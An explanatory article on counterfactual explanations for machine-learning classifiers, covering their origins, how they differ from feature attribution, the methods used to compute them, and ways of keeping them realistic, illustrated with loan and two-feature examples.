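# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers: how they are generated, what they show, and their limits in security

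## What a counterfactual explanation is and where the idea came from

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states how the facts of the case would have had to differ for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and tells her it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. The applicant learns one fact on which the decision depended, and a value of it that would have changed the outcome, without learning how the lender's software works.

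The software in this example is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "grant" and "refuse". It is usually fitted to past data by machine learning. Its input is a list of the applicant's features, which are measured properties such as income, savings and existing debt. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the classifier switches from one class to another. The original input is the case to be explained. A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual for short, is an altered version of the original input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, called the target class.

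*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that grants a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so the lender refuses. On a graph of salary against balance, the decision boundary is a straight line, and the applicant is on the refusal side of it. She would reach the line with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, with the other amount unchanged. Both are counterfactuals, and so is any combination of increases that adds the missing 25,000 to her score.

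A counterfactual explanation, in the general form that Wachter and colleagues give, states that the system returned score p because the variables V had the values (v₁, v₂, …), and that it would have returned p′ if V had had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …). Many such statements are true of any one decision. Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal one to be the one that changes the values as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs. They take this phrase from philosophy and turn the idea into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve.

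### From documents to loans

Explanations of nearly this kind go back to the expert systems of early AI research, which applied rules written by human specialists. In one textbook-style example, a program recommends a tax cut because the preconditions for one are high inflation and a trade deficit, and the country has both. Wachter and colleagues point out that this explanation amounts to two counterfactuals: the program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no trade deficit. These counterfactuals were easy to derive because a person had written the rule and it was short, whereas a classifier fitted to data may have no rule that anyone can read.

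David Martens and Foster Provost ran into that problem with text. They circulated a working paper on it, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, in 2011, and *MIS Quarterly* published their *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* in 2014. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) credits them with the first use of counterfactuals in predictive modelling. Their main case came from a firm that helps advertisers keep their ads off objectionable web pages. The data contained 25,706 pages and a vocabulary of 73,730 words, and a fairly simple linear classifier separated adult pages from the rest with 96.2 per cent accuracy on test pages. Managers and clients still wanted to know why the classifier had blocked a particular page.

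The usual ways of explaining the classifier failed. A decision tree built to imitate it grew to 327 nodes and agreed with it only 87 per cent of the time. A list of the words with the greatest weight needed more than 2,000 words to account for half of the test pages. So Martens and Provost explained one page at a time. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the page's class. Removing only some of the words does not change it. For one page the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

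Wachter and colleagues came to the idea from law and ethics, and named three aims for an explanation given to a person affected by a decision. It should help her understand why the system decided as it did, give her grounds to contest the decision, and show what would have to change for a better result under the current model. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, and someone who wants to contest a decision because she suspects an error would have to check them all. If a counterfactual mentions income, she can check that first.

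They argued that none of this requires anyone to disclose the model's internals, or "open the black box". Even the tiny neural network in their demonstration, which predicted law students' grades from three features, had 941 weights. Large networks of the day had more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds around seven items. An applicant could probably do little with the weights if she had them. The organisation also has trade secrets and other people's data to protect, and may fear that full disclosure would let people game the system. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on outside facts. They recommended offering one on request, whether or not the law required it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since said in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a credit-scoring case, that it could be appropriate to provide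 this sort of information.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged limits to their proposal. A counterfactual for one applicant gives no statistical evidence on whether a lender treats groups fairly, and it is not enough where people need to understand the system as a whole. A single counterfactual may also rest on a fact that is correct but that the applicant cannot change, which is one reason they wanted people to receive several.

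There is a small dispute over who had the idea first. Wachter and colleagues called the work of Martens and Provost the closest to their own in machine learning, but considered it tied to documents because it only removed words and did not extend easily to quantities such as height or weight. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) call that reading mistaken in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, where Provost is defending his own earlier paper. They restate the definition for features of any type: a set of features explains a decision if setting them all to chosen alternative values, such as the population average, changes the decision, and no smaller part of the set would do so. Both sides are partly right, since the published method only deleted words but the logic of its definition did not depend on them.

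### Scores for features do not say what change would suffice

Feature attribution, the main alternative to counterfactual explanation, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the classifier's output. Two popular methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model that should match the classifier near the original input. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much the output changes with each addition, and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders.

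A refused loan applicant who is told that income and loan amount carried the most weight still cannot tell whether a higher income would be enough, whether she would also have to ask for a smaller loan, or whether even both changes together would fail. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a toy system to show that this gap remains however well the weights are presented. The system has three yes-or-no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and approves whenever the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ reaches 1. When all three features are present, the score is 22, and SHAP gives them weights of 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest weight, yet removing it would not change the approval, because the score would still be 2.

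The paper also applies SHAP to the decision itself instead of the score. The weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is right about A₃. If the score is replaced with the product A₁A₂, the weights stay the same, though the system behaves quite differently. Under the original score, either A₁ or A₂ is enough to keep the approval, so overturning it means removing both. Under the product, removing either one is enough. The counterfactual explanations correctly reflect this difference, but SHAP misses it because it averages over the orders in which features can be added. A₁ comes before A₂ in half of those orders and after it in the other half. The feature added first gets the credit under the original score, and the one added second gets it under the product, so the averages are equal in both cases.

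LIME has a problem with scale, which Wachter and colleagues illustrate by fitting straight lines to a wavy curve of one variable around a single point. The line slopes up or down depending on how wide a stretch it has to cover. They then ask what value of the variable would bring the score down to −10. The line that follows the curve most closely at the starting point gives −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. The counterfactual is 2.15, which is correct because the search for it uses the curve itself. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point more generally, stating that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because they use its actual predictions.

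A counterfactual explanation is truthful only about the one alternative it describes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output varies with a particular feature. The best counterfactual may reach the target class by changing other features, in which case the user learns nothing about the one they asked about. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call counterfactuals and feature attribution generally incomparable. Attribution suits someone studying a model's scores, while someone who wants to know what would have overturned a decision needs a counterfactual.

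### Changing a record and changing the world

"Counterfactual" also has a stricter meaning in the study of cause and effect. A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others, and a counterfactual in such a model traces how a change affects every variable that depends on it, directly or indirectly. A counterfactual explanation only edits some fields of the record, holds the rest fixed and checks the classifier's output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues allow that it is causal in a narrow sense, since the inputs cause the system's output, which can be confirmed by changing them and running the system again, but this need not reveal anything about causes outside the computer.

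The loan rule of Karimi and colleagues shows how a counterfactual can be wrong when changing one feature also changes another. If people in the applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 to $85,000 also increases her balance by $3,000 to $28,000. Since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly the 225,000 that the rule requires, the counterfactual salary of $100,000 is $15,000 more than she needs. A counterfactual can also recommend a change that isn't enough. In another of their examples, a team that wants a better rice harvest might be advised to plant on higher ground, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the predicted yield may be no better than before. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual produces the situation it describes, in general, only if nothing else depends on the features that the person changes, which is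 rarely true of facts about people's lives.

"Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" is about recourse, the actions a person could take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. It says that a counterfactual tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out on purpose. Someone who checks her file for errors can treat each error as independent of the others, and a causal model that correctly links, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies is very hard to build, let alone explain to a layperson. This is a good defence when the aim is to contest a decision, but a much weaker one when the aim is to change the next decision. They admit that a new career that raises someone's income may also change other relevant facts. The advice also becomes outdated if the lender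 replaces its model before the person applies again.

### What researchers want from a counterfactual

One refusal has many counterfactuals, so researchers need criteria for choosing among them. Six properties recur in the literature, though papers measure them differently.

Validity is whether, or how often, a generated counterfactual receives the target class; *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) reports it as the proportion of people for whom the method achieves the desired outcome. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original input under a stated distance measure. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, uses straight-line distance when all features are continuous. Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes. Plausibility is how well it fits the distribution of real data; a counterfactual loan applicant aged 19 with thirty years of employment would be implausible.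 Actionability is whether the person or system could make the proposed changes. At a minimum, as *ACE* (2025) states, a counterfactual should change only mutable features. Diversity is how much the counterfactuals in one set differ from each other, and a diverse set gives the recipient a real choice.

Sparsity, which means changing few features, can conflict with proximity, which means keeping the total change small even if many features change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sorts existing methods partly by which of the two they favour. The vocabulary is not quite settled. For example, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) applies "diversity" to the features changed within a single counterfactual.

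### When the person reading wants the classifier to be wrong

An applicant who actually raises her income to £45,000 becomes the kind of borrower the lender wants, so the explanation that led her to do it can satisfy them both. But in a security setting, some of the people who supply inputs want the classifier to be wrong, and they may read its explanations.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a card payment that a system flags because it took place outside the cardholder's country. A second explanation might be that the money went to a casino, which this cardholder never visits. A bank's analyst can use either explanation to judge whether the alarm was sensible, and a genuine cardholder on holiday can use it to clear things up. A thief can also use it to learn what to avoid next time. Using the card closer to home would remove the evidence of fraud, but the card would still be stolen.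 Whether a classifier is in a security setting depends more on the people involved than on the industry, so a loan classifier is in one if some applicants are willing to misstate their income.

The founding papers noticed that people might game a classifier but mostly set the problem aside. Martens and Provost remarked in a footnote that authors may write differently once they know which algorithms will process their documents. They did not pursue the point, although a publisher whose page their classifier blocks could lose advertising income and so has a reason to game it. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to be less useful for gaming a system than full disclosure of its workings, but they did not test this, and a counterfactual could be less useful than full disclosure and still help someone game the system. They also described the small changes that make a classifier mislabel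 an image as essentially "a counterfactual by a different name", and observed that research on such changes had already produced techniques for computing counterfactuals on large neural networks.

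## Finding the nearest counterfactual

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the known answers in past data. The training software holds the data fixed, varies the weights, and minimises a number that measures the total error. Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual with the same machinery, except that they hold the finished weights fixed and vary the input. Their search minimises

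λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the classifier's score for the candidate, and y′ is the target score. The first term penalizes any difference between f(x′) and y′. The second term is the distance between x and x′, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to that distance.

The published formula minimises over x′ while maximising over λ. Taken literally, this gives any miss an infinite penalty, so the search must choose the closest input with exactly the right score. A computer can't work with an infinite λ, so in practice the search is a loop. It starts with a modest λ and random values for x′. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which small changes to x′ would reduce the total fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats until the total stops falling. If the score is still too far from y′, it raises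 λ and repeats the process. According to the documentation for *create_counterfactual*, a software function that implements the method, the user decides how close the score must be.

A neural network's score can rise and fall irregularly as the input changes, so the search may stop at a point that no small step improves, even when a much closer counterfactual exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. They used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and reported that any optimiser that could train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

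### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier computes the score z = 2a + b − 5 from two features, a and b, and accepts an input when z is 0 or more. The original input, (1, 1), scores −2, so the classifier rejects it. The decision boundary is the line 2a + b = 5.

The nearest accepted point by straight-line (Euclidean) distance is (1.8, 1.4), where a perpendicular from (1, 1) meets the boundary, about 0.89 away. Both features change, and a changes twice as much as b because it has twice the weight in the score.

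Manhattan distance, or the L1 norm, adds up the sizes of the changes. The Manhattan distance to (1.8, 1.4) is 1.2, while (2, 1) is closer, at exactly 1. Changing *a* by one unit adds two points to the score, and changing *b* by one unit adds only one. Both changes add the same distance, so the nearest counterfactual changes only *a*. Euclidean distance squares each change before adding them up. A small change to *b* then adds very little distance and a large change to *a* adds a lot, so the nearest counterfactual changes both.

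When a classifier uses dozens of features, the choice of distance can determine whether a counterfactual changes one or two of them or adjusts all of them slightly. Wachter and colleagues preferred Manhattan distance because they wanted sparse counterfactuals. They tried it on a network that estimates the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from eight variables, and looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. Of the three counterfactuals they print, two change only the insulin level and the third changes insulin and glucose.

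In the two-feature example, the search stops short of (2, 1). Suppose it uses Manhattan distance and the penalty λz², which asks for a score of exactly 0. If a rises by t and b stays fixed, the search minimizes λ(2t − 2)² + t. The slope is 8λ(t − 1) + 1, which equals zero when t = 1 − 1/(8λ). The search therefore moves a by less than the full unit needed for a score of 0, and doesn't move it if λ is 1/8 or less.

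| λ | Value of a where the search stops | Score z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.875 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.9875 | −0.025 |
| 100 | 1.99875 | −0.0025 |

The classifier rejects all four points, so none of them is a valid counterfactual. The squared penalty is almost flat near the boundary, so the last bit of movement would add more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. Raising λ moves the stopping point closer to the boundary but never onto it. Euclidean distance has the same problem. With λ = 1 and the distance squared, the search stops at about (1.67, 1.33), where the score is −0.33.

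The simplest remedy is to set the target score slightly past the boundary, at 0.1 instead of 0. The search then ends at a score of 0.1 − 1/(4λ), which reaches 0 when λ is 2.5. A larger λ overshoots the boundary slightly, but the value of a never exceeds 2.05.

### Penalties that stop at the right place

Aiming too far past the boundary can also lead to advice to change more than necessary. Many classifiers output a probability and accept an input when that probability is above 0.5. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a valid counterfactual only has to be on the right side of the threshold. A candidate with a probability of 0.6 already meets this condition, but a penalty on its distance from 1, the training label for the accepted class, favors changing it further.

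DiCE uses a hinge loss. For a counterfactual that should be accepted, the penalty is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability. The penalty is zero once s reaches 1, which is a probability of about 0.73 under the usual sigmoid conversion. When s is below 1, the penalty grows linearly as s falls.

In the two-feature example, a hinge penalty of λ × max(0, 1 − z) with Manhattan distance takes the search to (2.5, 1) for any λ above 1/2. The penalty's slope stays constant until the penalty reaches zero, so the search doesn't stop early. However, (2.5, 1) is half a unit farther from the original point than necessary, because the penalty reaches zero at a score of 1 and the boundary is at 0. Ending the penalty at a score closer to 0 would reduce the extra distance but leave a smaller safety margin.

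Even with a better penalty, the search may not always find a valid counterfactual, as Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge. They run it for up to 5,000 steps, but a complex classifier can cause it to get stuck at a poor solution.

### What counts as near

The two-feature example treats a unit of a and a unit of b as equally large changes. Real features can rarely be compared this way because, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes, their numerical scales do not map onto one another in any meaningful way. Someone has to decide, for example, how many pounds of income equal one year of employment.

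Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its three features are an earlier grade-point average (GPA), an entrance exam score and race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black. They asked what would have to be different for each student to get a predicted grade of exactly 0, which is the average. For a student above the average, the counterfactual describes a weaker record.

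In an earlier version of their paper, the search used plain Euclidean distance. For one white student with an exam score of 36 and a GPA of 3.9, it returned a counterfactual with an exam score of 39.2, a GPA of 2.6 and a race of 2.02. For three other students it returned race values of −0.65, 0.49 and 0.53. None of these race values means anything. The objective didn't restrict race to valid values, so the search varied it like any other quantity.

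They dealt with race by running the search twice, once with the value fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. The student with the GPA of 3.9 now kept the same race, but the counterfactual GPA fell to 1.2 while the exam score rose to 38.2. GPA varies by a few points and exam scores by dozens, so even a large drop in GPA adds little to the Euclidean distance. When they adjusted each feature for its standard deviation, the same student's counterfactual became an exam score of 32.3 and a GPA of 3.8. Changing only the distance measure had shifted the explanation from the student's grades to the exam score.

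The published version uses different students but supports the same lesson. It also shows that rescaling does not prevent fractional race values. With rescaled Euclidean distance, the search still proposed values such as 0.2 and −0.4 until Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1. Both black students in their table had below-average predictions, and in both cases the nearest counterfactual changed race as well as the exam score. In one, the student would have had an average prediction if he or she had been white and had an exam score of 33.5. Wachter and colleagues take this as a sign that the prediction depends on race, which the law often protects.

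Their published formula for the rescaled Euclidean distance divides each squared difference by the standard deviation, instead of by its square as is usual. As printed, the distance still depends on the units. If a lender recorded income in pence instead of pounds, income would count a hundred times as much.

### Scaling by the median absolute deviation

For their final results, Wachter and colleagues combined Manhattan distance with a different measure of spread, the median absolute deviation (MAD). A feature's MAD is the median distance between its values and their median. To calculate the distance between two inputs, they divided the size of the change in each feature by that feature's MAD and added up the results.

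For five incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £500,000, the median is £30,000. The gaps from the median are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £5,000 and £470,000, and the median of those gaps, the MAD, is £5,000. The standard deviation is about £189,000, almost entirely because of the highest income. Dividing by the standard deviation would make a £5,000 raise look trivial, even though the four lower incomes are only £5,000 apart. In the law-school example, MAD scaling with Manhattan distance gave results similar to those from rescaled Euclidean distance, but they were sparser and did not change any student's GPA.

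This scaling can change which feature the explanation names, even though the classifier stays the same. In the two-feature example, the boundary is 1 unit away along a and 2 units away along b. If the MAD of a is 1 and that of b is 4, the scaled distances are 1 and 0.5, and the nearest counterfactual is (1, 3) instead of (2, 1). The resulting explanation, "raise b", is true of the classifier, but it also depends on how b varies in the lender's data.

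MAD scaling fails when more than half the people in the data have the same value for a feature, such as zero for investment income, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by zero. A more basic objection is that spread measures how much people differ from each other, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for one person to change. Ages vary widely, so MAD scaling treats a change of several years as a small distance, even though no applicant can become younger.

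Features with no natural order need a separate distance rule. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance between categories on how common each one is, but rejected the idea because a new degree is hard to get however many other people have one. Instead, they counted any change of category as 1 and no change as 0, and let users set their own feature weights. This rule treats getting a new degree the same as changing telephone provider, but the problem is easy to see and correct.

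Wachter and colleagues' remedy for race also becomes awkward when there are many categories. *FACE* (2019), a paper on a rival method, describes it as running a separate search for each value of each discrete feature. Trying every combination of three features with five values each would take 125 searches.

### Solvers and the access they need

Gradient search is one of several ways to find a counterfactual once a distance to minimise has been chosen. Lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics and data science group in Munich, sort the methods by whether they require access to all of the model's internals, its gradients, or only its predictions. Methods with the strongest guarantees generally require the most access.

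Gradients are available for neural networks and other models whose score changes smoothly with the input. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 27 methods, describes gradient methods as efficient and highly scalable. It also warns that the search can end at inputs no real person could have. Minimizing distance alone does not prevent this. Gradient search guarantees neither a valid counterfactual nor the nearest one, except in simple cases. The two-feature classifier is such a case, because its score is linear and the search ends at the same point from any start.

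Integer programming finds the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, so it can guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one. It also suits categories well. A classifier usually stores housing status, for example, as three columns for "owns", "rents" and "lives with family", exactly one of which must be 1. Gradient search may return 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, but an integer programme excludes such mixtures. *FACE* credits Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, with a formulation of this kind for linear classifiers. Ustun and colleagues also applied integer programming to linear classifiers in 2019, with a list of permitted changes for each feature.

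Integer programming can also prove that no counterfactual exists. Suppose that in the two-feature example a cannot change and b cannot go above 2. The highest possible score is then 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so no permitted change will get the input accepted. A gradient search would also fail to find a counterfactual, but it could not show whether none existed or the search had started in a bad place. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to keep applying for a loan.

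Logical solvers extend this idea to more kinds of model. MACE, a method that Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, translates the classifier, the distance and any limits on the features into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether any input with the target class lies within a given distance. In the two-feature example with Manhattan distance, there is such an input within a distance of 1 but not within 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, so the nearest counterfactual is more than 0.875 and at most 1 away. Each further check halves this range, so the user can choose how precise the answer should be.

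These guarantees take much more computation as models grow. In many neural networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and each combination of on and off gives a different linear formula. If the law-school network's 40 hidden neurons were of this type, there could be as many as 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but Ahmed and colleagues report that methods in this family often scale exponentially badly on deep models or large datasets. SLDS LMU list integer programming as suitable only for linear models. That fits the early methods, but several of the constraint-based methods that Ahmed and colleagues test run on small neural networks.

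Decision trees need a different approach because they have no gradient to follow. A tree applies a series of threshold tests and gives the same output to every input that reaches the same leaf, so a small change to the input usually has no effect. But each path to an accepting leaf is a list of conditions, and the nearest input that meets them is easy to compute. Suppose a tree accepts if a is at least 2, and otherwise accepts only if b is at least 3. Starting from (1, 1), the nearest input that satisfies the first path is (2, 1), and the nearest that satisfies the second is (1, 3). Their Manhattan distances from (1, 1) are 1 and 2. The tree has no other accepting leaves, so (2, 1) is the nearest counterfactual.

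In a random forest, where many trees vote, this search is no longer certain to find the nearest counterfactual, because a change that satisfies one tree may not change the majority vote. Feature Tweak, which Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017, takes paths that lead to the desired class in individual trees, makes the smallest change that satisfies each one, and checks the result against the whole forest. This works well when satisfying one tree's path also changes the forest's vote, but the nearest counterfactual may need a combination of conditions that no single path contains.

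### Searching with predictions alone

The last group of methods requires only submitting inputs and seeing the classifier's decisions, so they work on any model, and an outside auditor can use them without access to the lender's code.

Growing Spheres, which Laugel and colleagues published in 2017, generates random points around the original input and searches further out until some of them receive the target class. It then undoes as many of the changes as it can, to make the result sparser. In the two-feature example, the straight-line distance from (1, 1) to the boundary is 0.894, but only about 3.5 per cent of the points on a circle of radius 0.9 are on the accepted side. A small sample may well include none of them, in which case the search moves outwards and misses the nearest counterfactual. With more features, the accepted share at such a radius is usually far smaller.

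A genetic algorithm also needs only the classifier's predictions. It keeps a population of candidates, ranks them by how well they satisfy the objective, and produces new ones by combining good candidates and altering them at random. It can handle categorical and yes-or-no features because no step requires a gradient. Ahmed and colleagues note that searches of this general kind do not guarantee the nearest counterfactual and can take many queries. Some methods save effort by searching a simple model that approximates the classifier, like the one LIME fits, but the result is only valid if that model is accurate near the classifier's decision boundary.

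A search that uses only a classifier's predictions can still be guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual if something is known about the classifier. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, by Blanc, Koch and colleagues, gives such a guarantee for classifiers that have yes-or-no features and are monotone, meaning that switching a feature on can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Suppose such a classifier has 1,000 features, all off in the input, and depends on just one of them, but we don't know which. Trying changes one at a time may take 1,000 queries to find it. Switching on half the features at once shows which half contains it, and repeating this finds it in about ten queries. The paper's algorithm builds on a more general way of using monotonicity. Its guarantee holds only if the classifier is monotone, which a neural network fitted to data may not be.

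## Keeping counterfactuals realistic and feasible

A search for the nearest counterfactual uses only the classifier and a distance, so it can end at a combination of values that no real case has. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) illustrates this with 10,000 points drawn from three clusters on a plane and a classifier that accepts any point whose second coordinate is above 6. For a rejected point in the lower right cluster, the sparsest solution is to move straight up. Growing Spheres and the integer programme of Ustun and colleagues both did this and produced counterfactuals in the upper right corner, where there are no data.

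According to *FACE*, classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially close to the decision boundary. An applicant who follows advice based on a counterfactual in such a region may get the loan and then default on it. Other advice is useless, such as an insurer telling an applicant with a severe disability to do more sport.

### Pockets with no training data behind them

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) devised a test of whether training data support a counterfactual. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the classifier correctly assigns to the target class, without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region of the target class that is not connected to any such example. The classifier is extrapolating there, so a doctor who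 relied on the explanation would have no known medical case to support it.

A computer can't check every point on a path, so the test uses chains of sampled points. It finds the nearest correctly classified training example of the target class and draws a ball around the original input that just reaches that example. It then samples random points inside the ball, runs the classifier on them, and links any two points of the target class that are within a small distance ε of each other. Every point with a chain of links to the training example is justified. For groups of linked points that don't connect to the example, the test samples further out, one shell at a time, until each group either connects to a training example or stops growing.

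Laugel and colleagues ran the test on four datasets, using a random forest of 200 trees for each and also a support vector machine for one of them. Between 29 and 81 per cent of the test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The share was highest for data on reoffending, where an average of 27 per cent of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. On Boston housing data, the share of cases was 63 per cent with the random forest and 29 per cent with the support vector machine.

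Laugel and colleagues then tried three published search methods on the riskiest cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals the methods returned were justified. The worst results came from a small dataset of iris flowers, while on the reoffending data every method reached at least 94 per cent. They conclude that such methods are vulnerable by construction, which is fair because nothing in the methods steers the search away from a pocket. On most of the data, though, the searches seldom ended in one.

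A counterfactual can pass the test for justification and still be implausible. Logistic regression never produces an unjustified counterfactual, because everything on the accepting side of its straight boundary forms one connected region. A counterfactual describing a 300-year-old loan applicant would therefore pass if its score were high enough. So would the counterfactuals in the empty corner of the three-cluster example, where the classifier accepts everything above a straight line. The test detects artefacts of the classifier, but judging plausibility also requires some model of the data.

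### Searching through compressed records

One such model is the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from the code. In a variational autoencoder, training arranges the codes so that a slightly altered code usually decodes to another realistic record. A search that alters the code instead of the record therefore tends to produce records that resemble the data.

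Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) call their version REVISE in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. It encodes the original input and runs a gradient search much like that of Wachter and colleagues, except that each step changes the code. The decoder turns the new code back into a record so the search can check its class and its distance from the original input. The search stops once the decoded record crosses the decision boundary.

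C-CHVAE, the method of Pawelczyk and colleagues, needs only the classifier's predictions. It searches outwards as Growing Spheres does, but it samples codes instead of records and decodes them for the classifier. Among the decoded records that change the prediction, it returns the one whose code changed least. The encoder and decoder are conditioned on features that must stay fixed, such as age, so a search for a 22-year-old covers records typical of 22-year-olds. If the codes leave the range seen in the training data, the method reports that it found no counterfactual consistent with the data.

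C-CHVAE does not need a predefined measure of distance between records, but its autoencoder in effect learns one during training, which is harder to inspect. On two credit datasets, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that their counterfactuals fitted the data better than those of three rival methods. They also tended to require bigger changes, which the paper measures in percentiles. For example, a rise in monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 might move someone from the 40th percentile to the 95th, a change of 55 percentile points.

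A search in latent space can still return an impossible record. Joshi and colleagues report results for a credit card client who is likely to default, using REVISE to explain a neural network and the integer programme to explain a linear classifier.

| Feature | Original | REVISE | Integer programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent bill | 2,050 | 2,059.79 | unchanged |
| Highest bill in the last six months | 2,240 | 1,548.96 | unchanged |
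| Most recent payment | 80 | 0 | 6,010 |
| Number of times overdue | 1 | 0.51 | unchanged |
| Total months overdue | 12 | 0.4 | unchanged |

The integer programme's counterfactual requires a payment 75 times as large and a change of marital status. REVISE spreads the change over more features, but its counterfactual contradicts itself because the highest bill is lower than the most recent one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that searching the records themselves, with explicit constraints, could prevent it. REVISE also gives the number of times overdue as 0.51, an impossible value that illustrates the difficulty with discrete features that Ahmed and colleagues report for latent methods in general. It also sets the payment to zero, which is unlikely advice for a client who wants to avoid defaulting.

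### Paths through real records

*FACE* avoids invented records by choosing the counterfactual from the training data. It also takes into account the records between the original input and the counterfactual. For example, a low-skilled mortgage applicant might be told to double her salary. People with that salary exist, but she may have to acquire new skills first. *FACE* therefore chooses a more distant record that she could reach through a series of common ones over a closer record separated from her by a region with little data.

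The method first turns the training data into a graph whose points are records and whose links join records that are close together. Each link has a weight, which in the paper's experiments is its length multiplied by −log p, where p is the estimated density of the data halfway along the link. For example, with natural logarithms, a link of length 2 through a region where p is 0.01 has a weight of 2 × 4.61, or about 9.2. Three links of length 1 through a region where p is 0.5 have a total weight of 3 × 0.69, or about 2.1, which is less than a quarter as much even though the route is 50% longer.

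The user then sets a minimum density for the counterfactual and a minimum confidence for the classifier's prediction. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path from the original input to each record that meets both minimums, and the record with the shortest path overall becomes the counterfactual. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to an 8 goes through a series of gradually changing zeros before it reaches an 8.

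The density estimate makes the method sensitive to its settings. In the paper's toy example, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser settings produced a good one, and even looser settings produced a bad one. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on *FACE*, notes that in practice the method either checks the density only at the midpoint of each link or replaces it with a measure that needs no density estimate. Large datasets are also a problem. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records, so that paper's experiments used only a sample. A dataset of 100,000 records would require storing ten billion entries.

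The records along a path usually belong to different people, each observed once, so they show that every stage exists but not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. Records of the same people over several years would be better evidence.

### Removing noise with the classifier as a guide

Diffusion models offer another way to keep counterfactuals close to real data. During training, software adds random noise to real records in many small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. The trained network can then turn noise into a new, realistic record.

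*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) steers this process towards the target class. At each denoising step, it calculates which small change to the partly denoised record would most reduce a counterfactual loss and shifts the record in that direction. It uses separate noise processes for numbers and categories, since a record can't be partly one category and partly another. The guiding classifier is trained on the diffusion model's own outputs. If this isn't the classifier being explained, the finished record has to be checked against the one that is.

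Many small steps take time, so the paper presents a faster version trained to use a tenth as many. Even fewer steps are possible, but plausibility fell as the number of steps decreased. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also applies a diffusion model to tabular data and tests it on four widely used datasets.

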